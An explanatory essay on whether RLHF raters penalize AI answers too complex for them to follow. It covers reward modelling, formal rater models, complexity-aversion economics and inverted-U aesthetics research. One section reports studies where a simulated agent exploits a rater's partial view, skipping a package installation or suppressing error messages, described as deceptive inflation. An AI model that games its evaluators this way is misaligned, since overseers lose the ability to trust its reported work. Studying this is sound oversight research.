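# Do human raters mark down AI outputs that are too complex for them to follow?

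## What the question asks and how human ratings train AI

Developers of AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on people's opinions of their answers. A rater, usually a paid worker, sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. After many thousands of these choices, the system learns to produce the kind of answer that raters pick. The method depends on raters being able to judge what they read, but as AI systems take on harder work, some of their best answers will be too complex for raters to follow. One guess is that raters mark those answers down. If so, training would push AI toward moderately complex answers, even where a more complex one is better. The guess has some support from psychology experiments, which have found that people's liking for certain kinds of pictures and music rises with complexity up to a point and then falls (an "inverted U").

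Suppose a user asks for a short program that tells whether a whole number of up to 20 digits is prime. One answer divides the number by 2, 3, 4 and so on up to its square root, and reports a prime if nothing divides it. Anyone who remembers what a prime is can see that this works, but it is slow. A 20-digit prime can take ten billion divisions, or many minutes in a language such as Python. The other answer uses the Miller–Rabin test. It subtracts one from the number, halves the result until it is odd, raises each of the twelve smallest primes to that odd power, squares repeatedly and checks the remainders. For numbers of this size, the test is always correct and finishes in a fraction of a second. But understanding why it is always correct takes some number theory, and a rater who knows none can't tell this program from one with a bug that makes its answers wrong.

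That rater might mark the second answer down because it confuses her or because she suspects a mistake. She might instead give it a default rating, the same middling mark she gives anything she cannot follow well enough to tell whether it is good or correct. Or she might mark it up because it looks like the work of someone who knows the subject.

Only a rater who marks down outputs she cannot follow penalizes complexity. A rater who gives such outputs a default rating scores the Miller–Rabin program below a clear program that works and above a clear program that plainly fails. She gives the same rating to every program she cannot follow, whether it is broken or brilliant, so her ratings of these programs don't reflect their quality. A rater who marks up rewards complexity, or at least the appearance of it, and there is some evidence that people do this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*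 (2026) collects studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

If good complex answers keep losing to good simple ones in an experiment, raters may be marking the complex answers down or may be giving them a default rating. To find out which, researchers have to compare the complex answers with bad simple ones.

### How a choice between two answers becomes training

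The standard way to train on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps: train a language model to follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a model to them, then optimize the language model against the preference model.

Once a model can follow requests, developers use it to generate two or more answers to each of a large set of requests, or prompts, and raters compare the answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done for a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. Two different models answered each prompt, and three to five raters scored the pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with a sentence or two of justification. Raters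 could search the internet but could not use AI tools. For science and programming prompts, the vendor recruited people with relevant degrees or work experience, who should be able to understand more than a layperson can.

A rater who can't follow the answers still has to favour one of them, unless she declares that neither is valid, because the scale has no zero and no "I can't tell" option. The team also filtered the ratings by agreement. For each pair of answers, it kept the three ratings closest to each other, dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points, and left ties out of the training of its reward models. This will remove some confused judgements, where raters guessed in different directions, but not confusion that the raters share.

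The resulting records are preference data. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that they are relative, because the rater only preferred the chosen answer to the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. Even when raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training.

Next the developers fit a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. They link the numbers to the raters' choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

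P(rater prefers A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices by lowering −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer) for each pair in the data, so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. If 73% of raters prefer the simple prime-number program to Miller–Rabin, the simple program ends up about one point ahead.

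The same formula shows how the three reactions would leave different traces in preference data. Take a clear good program with a score of 1 and a clear bad one with a score of −1, and let the raters' reaction fix the score of the program they cannot parse. (The scores are invented for illustration.)

| Raters' reaction to the program they cannot parse | Its score | How often it beats the clear good program | How often it beats the clear bad program |
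|---|---|---|---|
| Mark it down | −2 | 5% | 27% |
| Give it an average mark | 0 | 27% | 73% |
| Mark it up | 2 | 73% | 95% |

The table doesn't record the program's real quality. The reward model is trained only on which answer won, so a choice made out of confusion looks the same in the data as one made on the merits.

In the last step the developers train the language model itself, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Left alone, the policy would drift toward odd text that happens to score well, so the usual objective includes a penalty:

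maximize: average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. The ideal policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A modest preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose the starting model writes the simple program and Miller–Rabin equally often, and the simple program has a reward one point higher. The ideal policy writes the simple program 88% of the time with β at 0.5 and 98% of the time with β at 0.25, although 27% of raters preferred the other. Real training only approximates this policy. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the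 policy on the pairs directly, but the result still depends mainly on the raters' choices.

### What "complex" can mean

Complexity here means how much information a reader must take in and connect to understand an output. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give different results, as they do for the two prime-number programs.

Amount of detail is the number of separate points an answer makes. Adding a check for negative inputs, a remark on even numbers and three worked examples to the simple program would make it more detailed but still easy to follow. Length is the number of words or lines, and a bare Miller–Rabin program can be shorter than the simple program with its explanations. Difficulty of language depends on the wording. "A strong probable prime to base 2" and "a number that passes the test when we start from 2" describe the same thing, but the second needs less background.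 The underlying idea can also be difficult. A rater who wants to know why the test works needs some number theory however the answer is worded, though a good explanation can help them understand it sooner.

Only this last kind fully fits the worry about AI that outperforms its raters, and it is the hardest to measure. Much of the evidence concerns length because length is the easiest to measure. Raters often prefer longer answers, and reward models often score them higher, but an answer may be long because it includes more explanation. Raters could therefore prefer longer answers and still dislike hard ideas.

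### Taste and the inability to check

A rater may have a good reason to pick the simple program, such as wanting code that she can repair herself later. Developers sometimes explicitly ask raters to consider readability. Wang and colleagues, for example, had their programming raters assess whether the code had enough comments to be readable. An uncommented Miller–Rabin program would rightly lose marks under that instruction.

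For some requests, raters can judge only by taste. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Someone who prefers the plainer poem is not wrong. But if a rater rejects Miller–Rabin because she believes it gives wrong answers, she has failed to check it, and her choice still enters the data as a preference.

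A rough way to separate the two is to ask whether the rater would make the same choice after being told that both programs are correct and that one is many thousands of times faster on large primes. If she still wants the simple one, that is her taste, and a system that learns it is serving her. If she changes her mind, her original choice reflected what she could not see. Preference data rarely include this second choice, so a record of simple answers winning doesn't show why they won.

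Inability also differs from carelessness. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) discusses errors caused by boredom, fading attention and lack of time separately from tasks where non-experts struggle to grade answers at all. More pay and shorter shifts may prevent careless errors, but they don't help a rater who has never learned modular arithmetic. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) argues that once AI systems surpass people's ability to evaluate them, training on unreliable feedback risks rewarding what looks good on the surface.

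Google DeepMind, which trains such systems, has acknowledged the problem. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that raters who have difficulty evaluating the content of an answer, or who are too tired or indifferent to try, may simply assume that longer is better. The reward model would learn to favour length, and the policy would then exploit this. They add that new biases may become relevant as AI improves and rating gets harder. The length explanation is a conjecture based on general psychology and the known length bias of reward models; the team did not test it experimentally. It also points away from the idea that raters punish complexity, since raters who make this assumption would reward longer answers.

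### Where human ratings still enter training

This question matters more the more a model's training relies on human ratings, and that reliance was greater a few years ago. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe set the pattern for ChatGPT in 2022, went through three stages after its initial training on raw text, and RLHF was the central part. Lambert describes RLHF as one of several components of training by late 2026.

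Developers now use verifiable rewards where a computer can check the answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives mathematics and coding as the usual fields, since a program can compare the output with a known solution. For the prime-number request, an automatic test would pass both programs, but a one-second time limit would fail the simple one on large primes. With that limit, the complex program would win whatever a rater thought of it. Developers also want to reward qualities other than correctness, and the same paper mentions style, consistency and length as candidates. In the published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, developers added reward models for general preferences alongside the verifiable rewards in the final stage, to polish the result.

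AI judges have taken over much of the work of comparing answers that no program can check, largely because they are cheaper than human raters. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one AI judgement costs less than a cent. In constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a language model uses a written principle to choose between two answers, and RLHF then uses those choices.

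Written rubrics split quality into separate criteria for an AI judge to score. *JudgmentBench* (2026) calls rubrics and preferences the two dominant forms of supervision where verifiable rewards are lacking. The training signal can exclude people altogether. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports better creative writing without any human preference data. Human readers only evaluated the outcome, and they preferred the new model to its predecessor 70.5% of the time.

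Developers still use human ratings, though. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that it engages crowd workers to help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, even though they had the strongest AI judges. Many products also collect their users' opinions, with thumbs up and down or by showing two answers side by side, and some developers train on these. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is not public.

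Replacing the human rater with an AI judge or a rubric does not necessarily remove the problem. An answer can also be too complex for an AI judge to follow, and rubrics, whether written by people or models, often include clarity as a criterion. In one rubric that Lambert reproduces, for a request about museum exhibits, answers earn credit for coherent organization and for leaving out unnecessary detail.

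Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between the two sources is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but more bias. If raters as a group mark down what they cannot follow, the rule fails for hard material, because hiring more raters averages out noise but not a dislike they all share.

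## What formal models of a limited rater predict

The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) warns that people may give very low ratings to an advanced model's answers when they can't fully understand them, even if the answers are right. This is the harshest possible reaction, but in a simple model, milder raters can also end up favouring moderate complexity, and generous raters cause a different problem.

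### A rater with a default rating

The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An output of complexity c has a true value v(c). With probability p(c) a rater can parse it, meaning that she follows it well enough to judge it, and she then gives it its true value. Otherwise she gives it a default rating d. Her average rating is

R(c) = p(c) × v(c) + (1 − p(c)) × d.

Suppose an output's complexity c runs from 0 to 8 and its value is v(c) = c, so more complex outputs are always better. All raters can parse outputs up to complexity 4. Beyond that, the share who can falls linearly to zero at 8.

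If d is 0, raters treat any output they cannot parse as worthless. An output of complexity 4 scores 4. At complexity 6, half the raters see that the output is worth 6 and the other half give it 0, so it averages 3. The best output, at complexity 8, scores 0 because none of the raters can parse it.

If d is 3, raters who don't notice an output's value give it a middling mark instead. At complexity 5.5, 62.5% of raters give the output 5.5 and the rest give it 3. The average is 4.56, the highest on the curve. These raters don't dislike complexity, but their average rating falls beyond that point because fewer and fewer of them notice the extra value.

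| Default rating | Complexity with the highest rating | Rating at that point | Rating at complexity 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 4.56 | 3 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 7.06 | 7 |

Between 4 and 8, p(c) is (8 − c)/4, and setting the slope of R(c) to zero puts the peak at c = 4 + d/2. The curve therefore falls before c reaches 8 for any default d below 8, the true value of the best output. This makes an inverted U weak evidence that raters mark complexity down. The test is again whether raters prefer a bad simple output to the complex one. Raters with a default of 0 prefer a simple output worth 1 to the output of complexity 8, but raters with a default of 3 do not.

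If the default score is 7, the decline almost disappears. But a worthless output of complexity 8 also scores 7, because raters can't tell that it is worthless, so it scores higher than a clear output worth 6.

The model's prediction depends heavily on the assumption that value always rises with complexity. If the most complex outputs were actually worse, raters would be right to rate them lower. In the model, a rater's chance of parsing an output also depends only on its complexity, not on how well it is explained.

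### What training makes of the ratings

The RLHF objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) for the policy's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The policy should maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

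π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β).

Here Z is the rescaling factor. *EXACT* (2026) gives this derivation, credits the result to Rafailov and colleagues (2023), and shows that the solution is unique. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic correctness check. A flaw in human ratings therefore enters through the reward, r(y), and better optimization will not remove it.

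For any two answers a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Suppose the average ratings are used as rewards and β is 1. With a default of 0, the output of complexity 4 scores 4 points higher than the output of complexity 8, so training multiplies its odds relative to the complex output by e^4, or about 55. If the starting model wrote the two equally often, the ideal policy writes the simpler one 98% of the time. Raters who could parse both would have produced the same 55-fold shift toward the complex output. With a default of 3, the simpler output scores only one point higher, and its odds rise by a factor of 2.7. With a default of 7, the complex output scores three points higher, and its odds rise 20-fold regardless of its quality.

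Now suppose that the rater compares two outputs and can parse neither. Both get the default rating, so each has a 50% chance of winning. Adding raters only brings the observed win rate closer to 50%. The two outputs therefore earn equal rewards, and training leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the starting model writes three broken Miller–Rabin programs for every working one, the ideal policy does too. Whether the default is high or low, the ratings give training no signal for telling good outputs from bad among those that no rater can parse.

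A taste for familiar text could then break the tie. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that also measured this typicality bias in preference data, models the reward as true quality plus α log π₀(y), where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula above gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × e^(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

For two answers of equal quality, training raises the original odds to the power γ. If α equals β, γ is 2 and odds of three to one become nine to one. Where complex answers are less predictable, training therefore shifts the policy away from them even if every rater understands them perfectly. A shift toward plainer outputs during training does not prove that raters had trouble following the complex ones.

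### Raters who guess at what they cannot see

In the simple model, the default rating is just a number. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives something similar from the rater's beliefs. In its model, the rater sees only part of what an AI system did, such as the log of a software installation. She assigns probabilities to the things that could have produced that log and averages their values, weighted by those probabilities. Her choices between two logs follow the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to these averages. The training algorithm, however, treats her choices as if she had seen everything.

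Lang and colleagues assume that each course of events produces one fixed observation. They prove that, even with unlimited data, this training favours whichever policy looks best to the rater. If the truly best policy does not look best to her, the trained policy must have at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", it looks better than the truly best policy and she overestimates it more. In "overjustification", she underestimates it less than the truly best policy, but it achieves less of what she wants. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss the next steps.

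In one of their examples, an agent must install NumPy, a Python package. The log is normally empty whether the agent installs the package successfully or skips the job, so the rater has to guess which happened. The agent can also install the package in a way that produces a long log proving the work was done, but the rater would rather not read it. In simulated training with a rater who put a 90% probability on silent success, the agent skipped the installation. When the rater put it at 10%, the agent installed the package and produced the long log.

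Her belief about the empty log works like a default rating. A high default rewards the agent for doing nothing, and a low one rewards it for making its work visible, even when that has a downside. The second result suggests that if raters mark down what they cannot follow, a model might either give simpler answers or keep the complex answer and explain it at length. In the simple model, it could raise p instead of lowering c. Which response occurs would depend on how easily an explanation makes the answer clear.

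Lang and colleagues also show that developers who know the rater's beliefs exactly can correct for them in some cases but not others. If two accounts of what she values give every observation the same average value under her beliefs, they predict identical choices, and no amount of data can tell them apart. In another of their examples, an agent installing graphics software can suppress error messages. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent did this, so developers can learn only the average value of the two outcomes from her choices. In the NumPy example, her choices contain enough information, and training that took her beliefs into account produced an agent that installed the package without the long log.

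Failing to see something is different from failing to understand it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the approach to a rater who has the entire output in front of her, such as an attempted proof, but lacks the competence to tell whether it is correct. They also drop the assumption that people assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, which they consider unrealistic. Instead, an output has features, such as correctness, each present to some degree. Its true value is

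value = Σ (strength of the feature) × (how much the rater cares about it),

while her rating replaces the actual strength with the strength she believes is there. If a correct proof is worth 8 to her and she gives an unfamiliar proof a one-in-two chance of being correct, she rates it 4.

This version suggests that the default will vary among outputs the rater cannot parse. If she takes citations or a fluent style as signs of correctness, as some ChatGPT users did, her default will be higher for outputs that have them. When such outputs compete, she would then favor the ones with more of these signs.

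Lang and Forré suggest treating a rater's feedback as a judgment of what she believed the AI had done. In an early robotics experiment they cite, evaluators sometimes thought a simulated hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew about the mistake could still infer from their approval that they wanted the hand to hold the ball. Lang and Forré also mention showing raters only outputs they can judge correctly and relying on the model to generalize to harder ones. Their paper is theoretical and does not test either idea on language models.

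Neither model of beliefs favours a particular default. A sceptical rater marks down, a trusting one marks up, and the mathematics accommodates both.

### People choosing between complex options

Economists have measured what people do when a choice is too complex to work out, though mostly with gambles rather than written answers. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, use a formula with the same form as the simple model:

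average decision = λ × best decision + (1 − λ) × default.

Here λ is the weight people give to their own reasoning, and it falls as the problem gets harder. Enke and Graeber accept two interpretations. People may start from the default and adjust only partway toward the right answer, or they may reason through the problem with probability λ and otherwise answer at random around the default. The second interpretation is the simple model with λ in place of p(c).

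Online experiments with more than 3,000 people tested the formula. Some participants said how much a lottery was worth to them, such as one that paid $20 with a given probability. Others saw coloured balls drawn from one of two bags and estimated the chance that the balls came from a particular bag. Participants also said how certain they were of their answers, and those who were less certain gave answers closer to the middle. For lotteries, the sensitivity of valuations to the probability of winning was 33.5 percentage points lower at 50% uncertainty than at 0%.

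The researchers also made some problems harder without changing their content, by writing a 10% chance as (7 × 6/2 − 11)%. Uncertainty rose by 45% for lotteries and 48% for the bags, and answers moved further toward the middle. This shift raises the value people put on lotteries with a small chance of winning and lowers the value they put on those with a large chance, whereas a simple dislike of complexity would have lowered both.

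Enke and Graeber estimated the default at close to 0.5 for beliefs and around 0.4 of the top prize for lotteries. This is good evidence for a middling default in those tasks, but the quality of a computer program has no obvious midpoint, unlike probabilities and prizes. Enke and Graeber offer no theory of where the default comes from. When they raised the number of possible outcomes from two to ten to see whether the default would drop, the results were mixed.

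Other economic work supports the prediction that raters mark down complex outputs. *Simplicity and Risk* (Puri, 2025) reports that people demanded more compensation to accept a lottery as it became more complex, even when statistical features such as its average payout stayed the same. They also chose plainly worse options more often. The aversion to complexity varied with cognitive ability. In Puri's theory, people subtract a penalty for complexity from the value of a lottery.

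A penalty for complexity would do less damage to training than a default rating. A rater who subtracts two points from every complex answer still ranks a good one above a bad one, so the policy can learn which complex answers are good. Training will favor a simple answer only when the complex one is less than two points better. *Complexity Aversion* (2024) shows how a similar penalty can lead to partial simplification. It models an employer who sets wages for three levels of performance. If his aversion to complexity is strong enough, he pays the same wage at two of the levels, where he might otherwise have set three different wages. The analogy with raters is loose, because the employer is simplifying a contract that he designs himself.

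The two effects can occur together. Enke and Shubatt, who study what makes lotteries complex, distinguish the possibility that people undervalue complex options from the possibility that complexity makes their choices noisier. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, develop the second idea, but locate the difficulty in the comparison rather than in either option. Their chooser gets a noisy signal about which of two options is better, and she picks the better one with probability

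Φ(√τ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ measures how easy the comparison is. If τ is zero, she has a 50% chance of being right. The more informative the signal, the closer she gets to 100%.

A comparison is hard when one option's advantages nearly cancel the other's. Suppose two options score (10, 7, 9) and (3, 15, 5) on three equally important features. The first leads by 26 points to 23, but the differences on individual features add up to 19 points, so the ratio of the lead to the total difference is 0.16. If the first option instead scored (3, 14, 9), it would still lead by 3 points, but the differences would add up to only 5, giving a ratio of 0.6. People should find this second comparison easier. In an experiment, participants chose phone plans for an imaginary customer and later faced some of the same choices again. They contradicted themselves about 5% of the time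 when one plan was better in nearly every respect, and more than four times as often when the tradeoffs were hardest.

In this model, people make more mistakes as comparisons get harder, but they still choose the better of two options more than half the time. If that carried over to AI outputs, a better but more complex answer would keep a small advantage, and enough comparisons would reveal it. But the model assumes that the chooser starts with no idea how good either option is. A rater who can see that the simple prime-number program works already knows something about its value, but knows nothing comparable about the Miller–Rabin program.

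Adding a third option introduces a bias. Suppose a rater can't compare the complex program with anything, but she can see that one simple program is better than another. If she initially thought all three equally promising, this comparison raises her estimate of the better simple program and leaves her estimate of the complex one unchanged. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, her estimates become 2/3 for the better simple program, 1/2 for the complex program and 1/3 for the worse simple one. She picks the better simple program over the complex one every time, even if the complex one is best. Shubatt and Yang prove a general version of this result. The complex program ends up with a middling rating even though no one assigned it a default, and the same bias could arise whenever raters rank several outputs or remember earlier ones.

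They also prove that when people value a single option against a list of prices and can't compare it with any of them, their answers fall in the middle of the list on average. Scores for individual outputs on a fixed scale might therefore be pulled toward the middle in a way that direct choices between two outputs are not.

### When the default responds to experience

A rater's default might also adjust to the quality of what she sees. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) models a designer, such as a bank, who chooses a product's quality and how hard it is to evaluate. A customer gets imperfect information about the quality, which is less precise if the product is complex, and then accepts or rejects the product. The designer wants the customer to accept, and profits more if the accepted product is bad.

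If the customer would accept the product without further information, the designer makes it complex to give her less reason to change her mind. He does this even when the product is good, because she might misread the information and reject it. If she would otherwise reject the product, he makes it simple, even when it is bad, and hopes she will misread the information in his favour. A policy in training could produce the same pattern without planning it, because optimization against the ratings favours whatever raters accept.

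Complexity is not a reliable sign of poor quality in this model. Products become better and more complex when the designer's interests move closer to the customer's. They become worse and more complex when the customer needs the product more, because she is readier to accept it without good evidence. Competition between designers makes products better and simpler.

These results assume a rational customer whose expectations match the actual share of good products. Lang and colleagues describe a similarly idealized rater, whom they consider unrealistic. She knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about the consequences, so she would estimate its average value correctly even if she saw none of its outputs. But a rater who never finds out whether the programs she couldn't follow actually worked cannot correct her default, whether it started too low or too high.

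## Experiments on how liking changes with complexity

Formal models can describe a rater who dislikes complexity as easily as one who admires it, so only experiments can show which is more common. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how liking changes with complexity, mostly using pictures, shapes and music. Their best-known finding is the inverted U, in which liking rises with complexity up to a point and then falls. The evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests, and the experiments behind it rarely tested whether people could follow what they were rating.

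### Three explanations

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed the most influential explanation in 1971. *Berlyne Revisited* (Marin, Lampatz and colleagues, 2016) traces it to Wilhelm Wundt's nineteenth-century curve, which relates the pleasantness of a sensation to its strength. Slightly sweet tea may taste better than plain tea, but tea with ten spoons of sugar does not. Berlyne replaced strength with arousal, meaning how alert and excited something makes people. In his account, complex, novel or surprising things are more arousing. A little arousal gives little pleasure, a moderate amount gives the most, and too much is unpleasant, so liking should rise with complexity up to a point and then fall.

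The link between complexity and arousal has more support than the link between arousal and liking. In Marin and colleagues' experiments, people reported more arousal from more complex music, with a correlation of about 0.86, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But other researchers have often failed to find the inverted U, and physiological research has not supported Berlyne's concept of arousal. One critic also regretted that Berlyne paid little attention to how people understand art. A listener can easily follow a loud, busy piano piece and still find it too stimulating.

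Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, explain liking by how easily people take something in, which they call processing fluency, rather than by how exciting it is. They argue that people enjoy this ease and treat the enjoyment as a response to the thing itself. In one experiment they describe, people saw circles that stood out either clearly or faintly from the background. People rated the clear circles more favourably when they saw them briefly, but not when they had ten seconds to look. In another, people liked a picture more after reading a related word, such as "key" before a picture of a lock. This preference disappeared when the researchers told participants that background music might be affecting their feelings.

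If fluency alone determined liking, people would always prefer the simpler of two things, because it is usually easier to take in. Reber and colleagues add a second process to explain the inverted U. When something is very simple, people can see why it is easy to take in and give it no credit for that. As complexity rises, the reason becomes less obvious, so they are more likely to attribute their enjoyment to beauty. Eventually the thing becomes hard to take in and the enjoyment fades. This addition makes the theory harder to refute, because it can now explain both a rise and a fall in liking.

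A third explanation is Graf and Landwehr's pleasure-interest model, in which complex things can please people who work them out. *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* (Husselman, Filho and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's two stages. A viewer first reacts automatically, favouring whatever is easy to perceive. If the thing is hard to take in and she wants the mental stimulation, she thinks about it further, and becomes interested if she can make sense of it or confused if she can't.

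Husselman and colleagues report a test of this model in which Ball and colleagues asked people to rate the beauty of abstract artworks with two levels of complexity and five levels of meaningfulness. At the three highest levels of meaningfulness, people rated the complex works as more beautiful than the simple ones. At the two lowest, they gave complex and simple works similarly low ratings. This is one of the few results that separate complexity from understanding, and it does not look like people marking works down for being complex.

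Husselman and colleagues showed 16 people 27 pictures of graffiti, and liking rose with complexity. But they had chosen the pictures so that the most complex were also the most meaningful, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of meaning.

The three explanations lead to different predictions about the Miller–Rabin program. On Berlyne's account, a rater may dislike it because it overwhelms her. On the fluency account, she will tend to like it less than the simple program if it is harder to read, even if she eventually understands it. On the pleasure-interest account, understanding it could make it her favourite, but only if she has the time and inclination to try.

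### Different people, different curves

A group's average liking ratings can form an inverted U even if the people in it don't prefer moderate complexity. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) showed 30 young adults 144 computer-generated grey images, each made of many circles, squares, triangles or hexagons. Each image appeared for one second, and participants rated how much they liked it from 1 to 9. They then saw all the images again and rated their complexity. The researchers also measured complexity by the size of the compressed image file, since an irregular pattern takes more data to describe.

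Averaged over all 30 people, liking rose and then fell as complexity increased, in an inverted U. The researchers used an algorithm to group participants with similar ratings, and two groups fit the data best. Liking fell with complexity in a group of 20 people (a correlation of −0.79) and rose with it in the other 10 (0.87). Both groups found the images about equally complex, so they seem to have differed in taste rather than perception.

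In an invented example, two thirds of raters give a simple, a medium and a complex image scores of 7, 6 and 2, and the other third give them 2, 6 and 7. The averages are 5.3, 6 and 3.7, so the medium image scores highest although nobody likes it best. If each group's scores changed with complexity in a straight line, the average would too, and it could not peak in the middle. A reward model that learned these averages would also score the medium image highest, and training would push the policy toward outputs that are no rater's first choice.

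The sorting does not prove that there are exactly two kinds of people. The researchers tried between two and eight groups, so the algorithm could not have returned just one. They also tested a single inverted U shared by everyone, which fitted worse than the two groups. But they did not test whether each person has their own inverted U, peaking at a different level of complexity.

Some other experiments suggest that many people have a favourite level of complexity and like both simpler and more complex things less. *Individual Differences in Cognitive Style* (Callister, 1970) describes one in which Dorfman and McKenna showed students grids of green and white cells and grouped the students by the level of complexity they liked best. In every group, students liked grids less the further the complexity was from the group's favourite level. *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation* (Van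 Geert and Wagemans, 2018) cites studies of fractal patterns in which some people liked the patterns more as complexity rose, some liked them less, and some liked a middle level best.

The peak also depends on how much people enjoy the kind of thing they are rating. Benson, Kathios and Loui (2024), in *Predictive coding in musical anhedonia*, played 15 drum patterns from popular music to 287 people, who rated how much pleasure each one gave them. They had also filled in a questionnaire about how rewarding they find music. An inverted U fit the ratings better than a straight line, and its peak came at a higher complexity for people who found music more rewarding. For the most enthusiastic listeners, pleasure kept rising across the whole range of complexity. But the correlation between questionnaire score and peak was only 0.2, so enthusiasm accounts for about 4% of the variation in the location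 of the peak.

If raters of AI outputs differ in similar ways, the choice of raters partly determines how complex the trained model's answers will be. Recruiting people who enjoy mathematics may lead to a different model than recruiting people who just need the work, even if both groups understand the answers equally well.

### What people think they are rating

The curve can also change with what raters are asked. Marin and colleagues played 92 short excerpts of nineteenth-century piano music to 77 women who were not musicians. One group rated how beautiful each excerpt was, another how pleasant the experience was, and a third how much they liked the excerpt. In a companion experiment, other women answered the same three questions about paintings. The table gives the correlation of each rating with complexity, after adjusting for how familiar the music or painting seemed.

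| Question | Piano music | Paintings |
|---|---|---|
| How beautiful is it? | Inverted U | Rises (0.26) |
| How pleasant is the experience? | Falls (−0.26) | No clear trend (−0.16) |
| How much do you like it? | Rises (0.29) | No trend (0.02) |

For music, the effect of complexity depended on what raters were asked. Beauty ratings followed an inverted U, as Berlyne predicted, but pleasantness ratings fell with complexity and liking ratings rose. The inverted U explained only 11% of the variation in beauty ratings between excerpts. For photographs of everyday scenes, none of the three ratings showed a clear trend.

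Interest can also diverge from liking. In *Amount of stimulus exploration and preference as differential functions of stimulus complexity* (1968), Wohlwill showed 28 students slides of outdoor scenes and modern paintings for half a second at a time. The students could ask to see each slide as often as they wanted, and later rated how much they liked it. The number of looks rose steadily with complexity, while liking rose and then fell. On average, students looked more than eight times at Fernand Léger's *New York*, the most complex painting, and six times at Kandinsky's *Two Circles*, but they liked the Kandinsky better.

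The fall in liking for the paintings is weak evidence, though, because average liking was highest at the sixth of seven levels of complexity, and the seventh level had only one painting, *New York*.

Raters of AI outputs usually answer a different question, such as which answer is better or more helpful. None of these experiments shows which of the curves, if any, their ratings would follow. But the results suggest that a rater who takes "better" to mean "more pleasant to read" may favour simpler answers than one who takes it to mean "more impressive".

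### How strong is the case for the inverted U?

*Back to the inverted-U for music preference* (Chmiel and Schubert, 2017) reviewed 57 studies of music and classed 50 as compatible with an inverted U, five as mixed and two as incompatible. But it tested a "segmented" model, which means that a study can match just part of the curve. A study in which liking only rose counts as compatible because its music may all have come from the simple end of the range, and one in which liking only fell counts because its music may all have come from the complex end. The rises would also fit the view that people always prefer more complex music, and the falls would fit the opposite view. The review also covers studies of familiarity, so not all 57 are about complexity.

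A study in which liking only rises or only falls with complexity could plausibly show one segment of an inverted U, but testing that interpretation requires a wider range of complexity. In 1964, the psychologist Paul Vitz played people sequences of tones and found that liking rose with the amount of information in the sequences. Callister reports that when Vitz repeated the experiment with a wider range, liking rose and then fell. The second experiment tested the inverted U because liking could have kept rising.

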